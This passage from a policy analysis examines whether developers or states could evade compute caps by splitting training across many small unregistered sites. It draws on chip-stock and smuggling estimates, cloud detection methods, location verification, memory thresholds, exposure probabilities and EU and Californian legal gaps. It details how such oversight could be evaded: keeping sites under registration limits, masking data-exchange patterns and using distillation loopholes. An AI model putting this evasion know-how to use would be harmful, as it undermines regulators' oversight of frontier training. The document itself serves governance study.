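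Epoch AI now estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of these were running, assuming that a chip starts running three months after it is sold. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total sold grew at the same rate, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, and the run would need 0.2 per cent of it. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

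These totals are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* derives them from financial reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage, and the 90 per cent range for most entries spans a factor of about two. It leaves out smaller manufacturers and doesn't subtract retired chips.

75,000 chips are a tiny share of the stock, but that is a lot of chips to keep off a register. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI datacentre in the world had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. The developer would need almost as many, split into thousands of separate groups, and would have to prevent investigators who found one group from tracing the rest.

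Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, which left about 5.8 million H100-equivalents for everyone else. Excluding SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the chips that Chinese companies obtained legally, about 4 million remain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* can't fully break down who holds these. A developer limited to these chips would need roughly one in fifty of them.

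### Chips that have already escaped control

The best evidence on untracked chips comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world stock, a third of China's computing power and nearly nine times what the 10^26 run needs.

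Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that, according to allegations in indictments and press investigations, went missing or were on their way to China. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, and arrived at 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024, for example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000. Adding the chips that buyers imported without a reseller brought this estimate to 700,000 for the two years.

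The weakest input is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, so each chip in a known case represents four smuggled chips. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. Its range is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. At 10 per cent, the same cases would imply eight times as many chips as at 80 per cent.

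Other estimates are similar. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Its central estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total for 2024 and 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement adds less support than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI reused part of the CNAS method.

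Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, although countries' trade records often disagree for other reasons.

### What the known cases show

Two cases account for about 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server manufacturer Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of the hardware to China, but implies that most of the $2.5 billion went there. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia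 chips, and that Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100s. Most of the allegations on the list remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

If the allegations are true, a single channel can move enough chips for the 10^26 run before anyone stops it. The cases also suggest that large flows are hard to keep secret permanently. The Megaspeed gap was found when someone compared imports with a count of installed chips. Epoch AI says investigators who identify a repeat offender can often uncover earlier deals, so it assumes a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades.

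Small quantities of chips are easier to miss, and a run just past the limit in MIRI's draft treaty needs only 32 H100s. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that studies illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. C4ADS considers this almost certainly an underestimate.

However, smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Selling them is legal in China, and buyers can install them in large datacentres that the authorities could find. Under MIRI's draft, China would help enforce the rules, so many of the 660,000 smuggled chips would probably be registered. Smuggling figures are therefore better evidence of how badly export controls can fail than of how many chips would be available for a split run.

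### How a treaty would account for chips

The authorities would start with the largest datacentres, which are easy to spot because of their size and electricity use. The notes published with If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggest that the authorities could find these within days or weeks. To find smaller groups of chips, governments would require owners to report their chips, check distributors' sales and financial records, and interview technicians who build datacentres. The police could investigate suspected concealment, and international inspectors would oversee each country's search.

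Owners of small clusters might then have to move their chips to declared facilities, though they could still own them and use them remotely. This would take longer than finding the chips, because the facilities might need more space. The drafters also consider working in stages, with datacentres above 100,000 H100-equivalents registering in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. That would give inspectors time to build capacity, but would also give states more time to hide chips.

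New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher and colleagues would use this narrow supply chain to track new chips and prevent smuggling. The main exception is Huawei, which has a separate supply chain in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but for a complete count, China would still have to open Huawei's production to inspectors.

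Public data are far too incomplete for a chip register. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the AI clusters in Epoch AI's data make up only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, and that the Chinese figures are lower bounds. Governments could do much better with access to company records, but they would still have to track chips between sale and installation. At the end of 2025, about 4 million H100-equivalents had been sold but not yet installed, over 50 times what the 10^26 run needs.

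The table compares four split runs with a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents.

| Target (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed | Share of the world stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 32 | 1 in 1.25 million |
| 10^25 | 544 | 1 in 74,000 |
| 3.8×10^25 | 10,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10^26 | 75,000 | 1 in 530 |

Smugglers appear to have taken 3 per cent of the stock to China. If a register missed the same share, 1.2 million H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for. A treaty should do better than export controls because the importing countries would help. If the register missed only 0.1 per cent, 40,000 H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for, about half of what the 10^26 run needs. Those chips would also belong to many owners, and one developer would have to acquire a large part of them.

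Good accounting could therefore make it very hard to gather enough chips for the 10^26 FLOP run, but not for a run of 10^24 FLOP, because no inventory of millions of chips will be accurate to within 32 chips. The draft also lets people keep small groups of chips without registering them, so the developer might not need any missing chips.

### Older chips

A register would be easier to maintain if chips could report their own location or use, but today's chips have only limited security features. The drafters cite an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that secure controls would take two to five years to develop. They think owners could then retrofit existing chips in one or two years, but only those the authorities were already tracking.

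Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 900,000 A100s sold in 2022 and 2023, and 3.6 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024. The 10^26 run would need about 2 per cent of those H100s and H200s. The 625-site run would need about 31,000 A100s, or 3.5 per cent of that total. These older chips will become a smaller share of world computing power as manufacturers sell more new ones, but that won't make a split run harder, because the number of chips a developer needs stays the same.

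Chips also get cheaper as they age. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years, which suggests that a chip should lose about half its value in that time. The A100 seems to have held its value somewhat better. Its price is $12,000 in Epoch AI's sales data and $7,000 in Rahman's 2026 cost model. The last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release, when many of the chips still work. If their owners sell them, records from the factory and the first sale won't show where they went, so a register would also have to cover second-hand sales.

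A treaty would slow this loss of value. If new chips improved by only 6 per cent a year, as Rahman assumes, owners would have less reason to replace old ones, and fewer used chips might reach the second-hand market. Chips would also still break down. At about 36 hardware failures a day, the 75,000 chips would have about 27,000 failures in 740 days. If a third of these required a replacement chip, the developer would have to find about 9,000 more.

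### Companies, volunteers and states

The leading AI companies already use far more chips than a split run needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Anthropic 1.2 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, whose large datacentres would be among the first on a register, so they would need a separate stock to train in secret. They could afford one, since OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, 13 times the hardware cost of the 10^26 run. Acquiring 75,000 chips without a supplier, employee or auditor noticing would be harder.

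A smaller company could more plausibly assemble the 544 chips needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, one seller in China's resale market told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Two or three orders of 200 to 300 chips would be enough for the run.

A volunteer network doesn't have to buy chips, because its members already own them. Covenant-72B averaged 17 participants and used about 300 H100-equivalents at a time. That is enough to pass 10^24 FLOP within months, but only 1/250 of what the 10^26 run needs. Folding@home's peak output equals that of about 3,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, so even 20 networks of that size would fall short. Volunteer networks also have to recruit in public, so the authorities can easily notice them, though they may not be able to stop them easily.

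A state has the best chance of gathering chips, because it controls its own customs service, police and register. One with its own chip industry could also divert new production. Huawei made about 45,000 H100-equivalents per quarter in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the 10^26 run would take about five months of that output. MIRI's treaty proposal accepts that international oversight of a country's chip count might not be enough if its government deliberately undermined the process.

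Countries that stayed outside the treaty would be another source. About 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI. The other 18 per cent would be about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that non-members' stocks would shrink as chips wore out and export controls blocked replacements. But this would take years, and the team considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join.

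A state also has less need for tiny sites. If its own authorities ignored the 16-chip limit, it would only have to avoid discovery by foreign governments and inspectors. The drafters are unsure whether anyone could reliably find a site with 1,000 chips. Three such sites could reach 10^26 FLOP of local-equivalent compute in 740 days if splitting the run reduced their training progress by no more than a third. They would need much faster connections than small sites would, but only 3,000 chips instead of 75,000.

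## Detecting a split run and redrawing the threshold

How a regulator could detect a split run depends first on whether the developer rents or owns the chips. Renting creates daily records at a cloud company, while owning may leave little more than a record of the purchase.

### Rented chips

Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could detect compute structuring mostly with information they already collect. They make five assumptions:

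1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training.
2. These companies can record each job's hardware, duration, energy use and data traffic without looking at the customer's code or data.
3. They check who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs to one another or to a central regulator.
5. Developers want a new model within about 18 months.

The fourth assumption is the furthest from reality. Seferis and Fist say that such reporting only partly exists, and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate.

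Seferis and Fist's method first sorts jobs using limits on total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between servers. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three limits or if the customer declares it as training. It counts as "potentially training" if it exceeds any one of them. To enforce a threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10^24 for a single job, so that the method also picks up jobs a hundred times smaller than a run at the threshold.

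A second algorithm then adds up each customer's suspect jobs. If the jobs ran one after another, it combines all their operations. If they ran at the same time, it combines only those that exchanged more than a set amount of data. It also checks mixtures of sequential and simultaneous jobs. The customer faces an inspection if the combined total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three to four years. Five consecutive jobs of 3×10^25 operations each, for example, would total 1.5×10^26 and trigger an inspection under a 10^26 threshold.

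The limit on data exchange therefore decides whether the method can find a split run. Seferis and Fist would set it a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of ordinary data parallelism, which is the size of the model multiplied by the number of training steps. For DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters at 32 bits and 235,000 steps, that traffic is about 630,000 terabytes. A site with a compressed 160-billion-parameter replica would send about 4.3 gigabytes every nine and a half minutes, or 480 terabytes over 740 days. A limit of 630 terabytes, one-thousandth of the DeepSeek-V3 traffic, would miss this site. A limit of 63 terabytes would catch it, but many businesses ordinarily have that much traffic over two years.

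Seferis and Fist give three reasons why low-communication training would still be visible. A training job normally exchanges no data with the outside world, so even a thousandth of the usual traffic looks suspicious. The exchanges also come at regular intervals. And when Seferis and Fist wrote, developers had tested these methods only on a few small servers. This last reason is much weaker since Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues also think developers could probably mask the pattern of their exchanges.

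Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the parallel jobs exchanged almost no data. This could happen with a mixture-of-experts model whose experts train separately and are combined only for some final fine-tuning. Researchers have tried this on small models, but nobody has shown that it works at frontier scale. If it did, the method would treat the jobs as unrelated, and regulators might then need chips that can prove what they have been running. Citing earlier work, Seferis and Fist expect that building this feature into AI hardware would take two to four years.

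### What cloud companies would have to share

Kryś and colleagues are less optimistic about the cloud companies. They think providers will struggle to detect parallel jobs unless they share information, and that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly. A provider that rents out one site sees a small customer sending data to addresses elsewhere. Someone would have to compare its records with other providers' records to see that the site is part of a larger training run.

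The first assumption is another weakness. Only a few companies can host a whole frontier run, but any company with 16 H100s to rent could host one site of a split run. An agreement among the ten largest providers would therefore leave out many possible sites. In a month, 16 H100s can perform at most about 4×10^22 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, far below the suggested limit of 10^24 for a single job. The first stage would flag such a job only because of its fast internal connections, which many harmless jobs also have. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few customers can afford frontier training, but that argument doesn't apply to jobs this small.

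TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that new US Commerce Department rules on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes them as a first step towards blocking Chinese companies from clusters that could train advanced models. Such rules give cloud companies a reason to identify their customers, but they don't create the shared record of small jobs that the detection method needs.

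### Registers and chips that report their location

If the developer owns the chips, no cloud company sees the work. For this case, Rahman rates how well several measures would work against a state and against anyone else. The ratings are judgements and do not come from tests.

| Measure | Against non-state developers | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location verification | High | Medium | Low |
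| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic as very weak against any developer, and rejects bandwidth caps as impractical because they would place an extreme burden on the public.

A register is especially useful against split runs because splitting wastes so much computing power. The developer needs more chips than it would in a central cluster, and so has more to account for. Location verification would let the authorities check the register without visiting every chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signal can't travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip through optical fibre takes 2 milliseconds, the chip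 is at most about 200 kilometres away.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. This is usually enough to show which country a chip is in, but a circle of that radius covers more than 1,200 square miles, so inspectors would need an address from the register or some other source to find the building. They also couldn't tell from the signal alone whether 32 chips were in one room or in two towns ten miles apart, although MIRI's draft treaty treats those cases differently.

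Rahman expects that the authorities would notice if a large number of chips stopped reporting. This is plausible for the 75,000 chips of the 10^26 FLOP run, but less so for the 544 chips of the 10^25 FLOP run, because chips also stop reporting when they break. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1, 20 million chips would have nearly 10,000 hardware failures a day.

A stricter option is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a licence that the authorities periodically renew. An unregistered chip would eventually stop working, so the authorities wouldn't have to find it. A related proposal, the "fixed set", restricts fast communication to an approved group of chips. Rahman says this would directly block the exchanges that split runs depend on, but they need only about 100 Mbit/s, so a fixed set would stop them only if it also restricted connections as slow as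 ordinary broadband.

Rahman says owners can't add these controls to existing chips unless the chips already have suitable firmware. The controls would also have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe the record of hardware security as mixed at best. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security features made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

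### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The bill was not yet law in early December, but Eastland reported then that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

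Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department could choose between on-site audits, location signals and other methods, and would have a year after the law passed to impose them. Manufacturers would not have to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the point is sound, because an audit the owner expects is much weaker evidence than a surprise one. The bill would also make manufacturers pass on credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

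The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

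On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) adds that the tool is free. A program on each server sends Nvidia data about the chips. TecnoAndroid reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and with two newer generations. It can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on the newer two. Rahman's 625-site run uses A100s, which are too old for the tool. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

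The bill and the software are both meant to keep chips out of China. The bill's requirement covers only exported chips, so it wouldn't apply to chips that a developer in the United States bought domestically. As TecnoAndroid notes, knowing where a chip is also doesn't show who is using it. These measures could still help against split runs, because they would be the first large test of whether chips can report their location reliably.

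### Whistleblowers, inspections and financial records

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so they could start at once and would cover every chip already in use. Rahman argues that they suit split runs because each site needs people to buy, install and repair its hardware, and any of them might report the run. If one technician looks after 15 sites and ten engineers direct the training, a 34-site run needs about 13 people, a 625-site run about 52 and a 4,706-site run more than 320. MIRI makes a stronger claim in its post on illicit distributed training, saying that a network would need "tens of thousands of nodes" and that nobody could guarantee the silence of every technician. But the largest run in Rahman's table has fewer than 5,000 sites.

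A US bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who report illegal chip exports. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that an informant would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. The Commerce Department would have to set up a secure reporting platform within 120 days and investigate credible reports within 60 days, and employers could not punish staff for lawful reports. The Senate passed the bill in 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives.

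The bill does not cover unauthorised training, so Rahman proposes a parallel programme with rewards tied to the size of the fines. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so a reward of 10 to 30 per cent would be $100,000 to $300,000, less than a year's pay for an engineer earning $400,000. A treaty would need heavier penalties, or rewards that don't depend on fines. Neither change would help much against a government that controls its own police and courts, which is why Rahman rates whistleblowing as weak against states.

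Challenge inspections, which take place at short notice, can reach sites in another country if its government has agreed to them. Rahman cites the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. At that rate, inspectors would make 36 visits during a 740-day run. Thirty-six random visits would almost certainly miss a few dozen small sites in a large country, so inspections are mainly useful for checking leads from other sources. Rahman also recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because newer methods allow training to continue when individual sites drop out.

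Banks and suppliers are one source of such leads. Rahman doesn't rate financial intelligence separately, but considers it very well suited to split runs and thinks purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars are easy to detect when private companies make them. Banks already look for customers who divide large transactions to stay below reporting limits, and authorities could look for divided chip purchases in the same way. This works much better for the $441 million run than for the $1.6 million run, which costs about what an ordinary technology company or laboratory might spend. A state can also pay for chips from secret budgets that no foreign bank sees.

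### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine measures like these into a scheme for verifying international agreements. It has six layers:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record samples of the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of activity
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

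Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own, so that the scheme still works if one fails. The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

The six layers do not amount to six separate chances of catching a split run. The scheme has to verify that developers describe their declared work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, that known datacentres do nothing undeclared, and that nobody has hidden datacentres or large scattered collections of chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. Only the last check applies to a split run on undeclared chips. Power meters and data recorders in a declared datacentre cannot detect chips in another town, so the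 technical layers need other tools. These are chips that block forbidden work and a chain of custody, in which inspectors verify the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction.

Random checks would work well against large runs. If the world had 40 million registered chips and inspectors checked 1,000 of them at random, they would have an 85 per cent chance of choosing at least one of 75,000 missing chips. The chance would fall to 1.4 per cent if 544 chips were missing and to less than 0.1 per cent if 32 were. To have an 85 per cent chance of finding the 544-chip run, inspectors would have to check about 140,000 chips. They would also have to spend time investigating chips that were missing for innocent reasons.

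Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and they suggest that people with few chips could be exempt from custody checks. This exemption would suit a treaty concerned with frontier models, but under a cap of 10^24 FLOP it would cover the chips that most need checking, because two exempt owners could together exceed the cap.

### A threshold on memory

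A regulator can make small sites less useful instead of looking harder for them. To do this, Rahman proposed a memory threshold of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s, and MIRI added it to its draft treaty.

The memory threshold closes a gap in rules that measure only speed. Under such a rule, a site with 50 A100s could have 4,000 GB of memory and hold a much larger model than a site with 16 H100s. The next table shows how many chips an unregistered site could have with and without the memory threshold.

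| Chip | Speed limit only | Speed and memory limits | Speed of the site under both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 16 | 5 H100-equivalents |
| GH200 (144 GB) | 16 | 8 | 8 H100-equivalents |
| H100 (80 GB) | 16 | 16 | 16 H100-equivalents |
| GB200 NVL72 chip (192 GB) | 7 | 6 | 14 H100-equivalents |

The threshold does not affect a site with 16 H100s, which has exactly 1,280 GB. Rahman's cheapest two-site run for 10^24 FLOP uses such sites, as do the two largest runs, which have 2,880 and 4,706 sites. The threshold therefore affects only the runs in between, which use GH200s or A100s and range from about 3×10^24 to 4×10^25 FLOP. It would not stop a developer from breaking the treaty's own cap.

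MIRI and Rahman both estimate that the threshold would force a developer to use about five times as many sites, though only Rahman specifies that this is for a model of equal quality. They differ on the cost. In April 2026, MIRI wrote that the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. In May, Rahman put the increase at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The difference in scale may explain part of the gap, but neither source discusses it.

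Needing five times as many sites would raise the cost this modestly only if each site were much cheaper. By Rahman's method, the hardware for a site costs about $706,000 with 50 A100s and $226,000 with 16. Five of the smaller sites would therefore cost 1.6 times as much as one larger site, a ratio between the two estimates. If the developer instead needed five times as many sites with 16 H100s in each, the cost would rise more than fourfold. The extra cost is therefore a weak deterrent, and the main benefit is that the authorities have more sites to find.

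Rahman considers the burden on other people low, because ordinary workstations and a single server with eight H100s stay well below the proposed threshold of 1,280 GB. Animation studios would also be unaffected if their graphics cards use a different type of memory. But Rahman also says that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would have to register, which doesn't match that threshold. A university laboratory with 20 A100s, which together are only about as fast as 6 H100s, has 1,600 GB and would have to register for the first time.

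A regulator could also lower both limits, which would make a split run more awkward but not prevent it. If an unregistered site could have only 8 H100s and 640 GB of memory, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about four sites instead of two, still with 32 chips in total. Each site could hold a model of about 45 billion parameters. The developer would have to train that model on about four times the optimal amount of text, which by Rahman's figures should reduce the quality-adjusted compute by less than a third.

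### The chance that someone finds a site

More sites give the authorities more opportunities to find one. Suppose that each site has the same chance p of exposure in a year, whether through a report, an inspection or an accident, and that what happens at one site doesn't affect the others. The chance that at least one of n sites is exposed within t years is then

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of being exposed each year, a run with 34 sites has a 7 per cent chance of exposure over two years. The chance rises to 71 per cent for 625 sites and over 99.9 per cent for 4,706. Nobody has measured the true rate, so the table also gives results for rates ten times lower and higher.

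| Sites | 0.01% a year | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 34 | 0.7% | 7% | 49% |
| 170 | 3% | 29% | 97% |
| 625 | 12% | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 4,706 | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the memory threshold raised the number of sites fivefold, from 34 to 170, the chance of exposure at the middle rate would rise from 7 to 29 per cent (see the row with 170 sites). Exposure also has to come early enough to stop the training. At the same rate, the first exposure would take two and a half months on average with 4,706 sites, but 19 months with 625, by which time most of a two-year run would be over.

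The assumption of independence is doubtful, because one organisation would set up all the sites, and how careful it is would affect how easy every site is to find. Suppose that nine developers in ten have a rate of 0.01 per cent per site and the tenth has a rate of 0.91 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of exposing a 625-site run falls from 71 to about 21 per cent. For 4,706 sites it falls from near certainty to about 65 per cent. The simple calculation therefore overstates how often the authorities would catch a competent developer.

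The risk of a leak from the small group that directs the run doesn't depend on the number of sites. If that risk were 5 per cent a year, a two-site run would have a 10 per cent chance of exposure over two years, compared with 0.4 per cent from the sites alone. For small runs, an informant close to the leadership is likely to help the authorities more than any search for sites.

Finding a site helps only if inspectors also recognise it as part of a split run, since 16 H100s are lawful on their own. If they recognised only one exposed site in ten, the effective detection rate per site would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent a year, and the chance of uncovering a 625-site run would drop from 71 to 12 per cent. Losing one site would hardly slow the training.

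One recognised site could expose all the others. Rahman and MIRI both expect that an inspection might turn up evidence of the wider network. The sites have to exchange updates, directly or through a server, so an inspector who can examine a working machine has a good chance of finding traces of the others. The model may also be evidence. A site with 16 H100s can perform about 8×10^23 useful FLOP in 740 days, so a partly trained model that had clearly taken ten times that much compute must have been trained partly elsewhere.

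The authorities would need legal powers to follow up such evidence before they had proof of a violation. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly costly steps: asking for an explanation, investigating further, demanding more intrusive checks, and ordering a temporary halt to the chips' work. A split run gives inspectors a reason to move through these steps quickly and at several suspected sites at once, because the other sites can keep training while the first site's owner is still answering questions.

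## Whether splitting defeats a compute cap

The argument that splitting defeats a compute cap has five premises, and all of them have to hold for the same run:

1. A developer can gather enough chips at sites below the registration threshold. This is likely for 32 chips and plausible for 544, but probably only a state could gather 75,000.
2. The sites can train one model together. Covenant-72B's participants did so about 17 at a time, but nobody has tried it with hundreds.
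3. The model is good enough to matter. A run just past 10^24 FLOP matters only under a cap as low as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, and even the $3.8 billion run would yield only about as much quality-adjusted compute as GPT-4's.
4. Nobody discovers the operation in time. The developer's chances are good with a few sites and poor with thousands.
5. No other legal duty applies to the run or to the finished model.

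A larger run produces a better model, but it needs more chips and is easier to discover. The argument that splitting defeats a compute cap is therefore strongest when the cap is low. What counts as defeating the cap, and whether another duty applies, both depend on the kind of rule.

### What would count as defeat

A transparency law works if regulators know about the advanced models that people use. One undeclared model with few users does it little harm. Export controls limit how much computing power a country has, so they fail only if the country can get far more chips or needs far fewer. A ban has to stop everyone from building a dangerous model, so a single successful developer could defeat it.

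Rahman argues that a developer could evade the draft treaty, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 in the same way, by spending enough on small sites, because regulators can't apply rules to models they don't know exist. That is true of models that developers keep secret, but the European and Californian laws deal mainly with models that developers release.

### Laws that count a model's total compute

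Both laws count the compute used for a model, wherever the chips are. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If they combine several sets of weights, for example by averaging them, they must include the compute used to train every set. DiLoCo combines its replicas in much the same way at each exchange, so a developer with 34 sites could hardly claim to have trained 34 small models. The total also includes the operations that splitting wastes, so a split run reaches the legal threshold after less training progress than a central run.

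The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers should estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts, so a developer who planned to sell the model could miss the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission long before finishing the model.

Selling the model would also draw attention to it. The 10^25 FLOP threshold creates only a presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model also falls into the systemic-risk class if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria for such a decision, and none of these depends on finding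 the chips.

The model from a 34-site run might still fall outside the capability test, which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. If the developer understated the compute, the Commission could find this hard to prove, especially as it accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. But missing the model would weaken the law only slightly, since its strictest duties are meant for the most advanced models.

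Responsibility is less clear when many people contribute chips. The Commission usually treats the coordinator of a joint project as the provider. This approach fits cases where a single organisation splits a training run, but it would be harder to apply to a network without a coordinator.

California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and its definition doesn't mention location. The main public report is due only when the developer makes the model available to others. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A company with revenue below $500 million that kept its model to itself would have few duties beyond reporting serious incidents and making no false statements about catastrophic risk. Those duties would be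 the same if all its chips were in one building. A larger company would have no financial reason to spend $3.8 billion on scattered hardware to avoid a maximum penalty of $1 million.

Companies also have cheaper ways to stay under the European threshold. The Commission's guidelines don't count the compute used to train a larger "teacher" model toward the total for a model distilled from it. Harned describes a company that sells a student model below the threshold and keeps its teacher, which is above the threshold, off the European market. The student might still meet the capability test. The teacher could also count as on the market if the company used it for internal processes essential to a service it sold.

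There is another gap when unrelated companies train the same model in turn. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if it adds more than a third of the original compute. If one company used 9×10^24 FLOP and another added 2×10^24, the total would pass 10^25 without either clearly having to notify the Commission. A single developer could not use this gap by hiring several companies, because work done on a provider's behalf counts as the provider's own.

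### Limits that apply to each cloud customer

Rules that require cloud companies to check large customers are easier to avoid. Dean Ball makes this argument in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, which he wrote after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required checks on customers who used enough compute to train a model covered by the law. Ball points out that developers can work out from such a limit exactly how small each part of a run has to be, and they might need only three or four parts.

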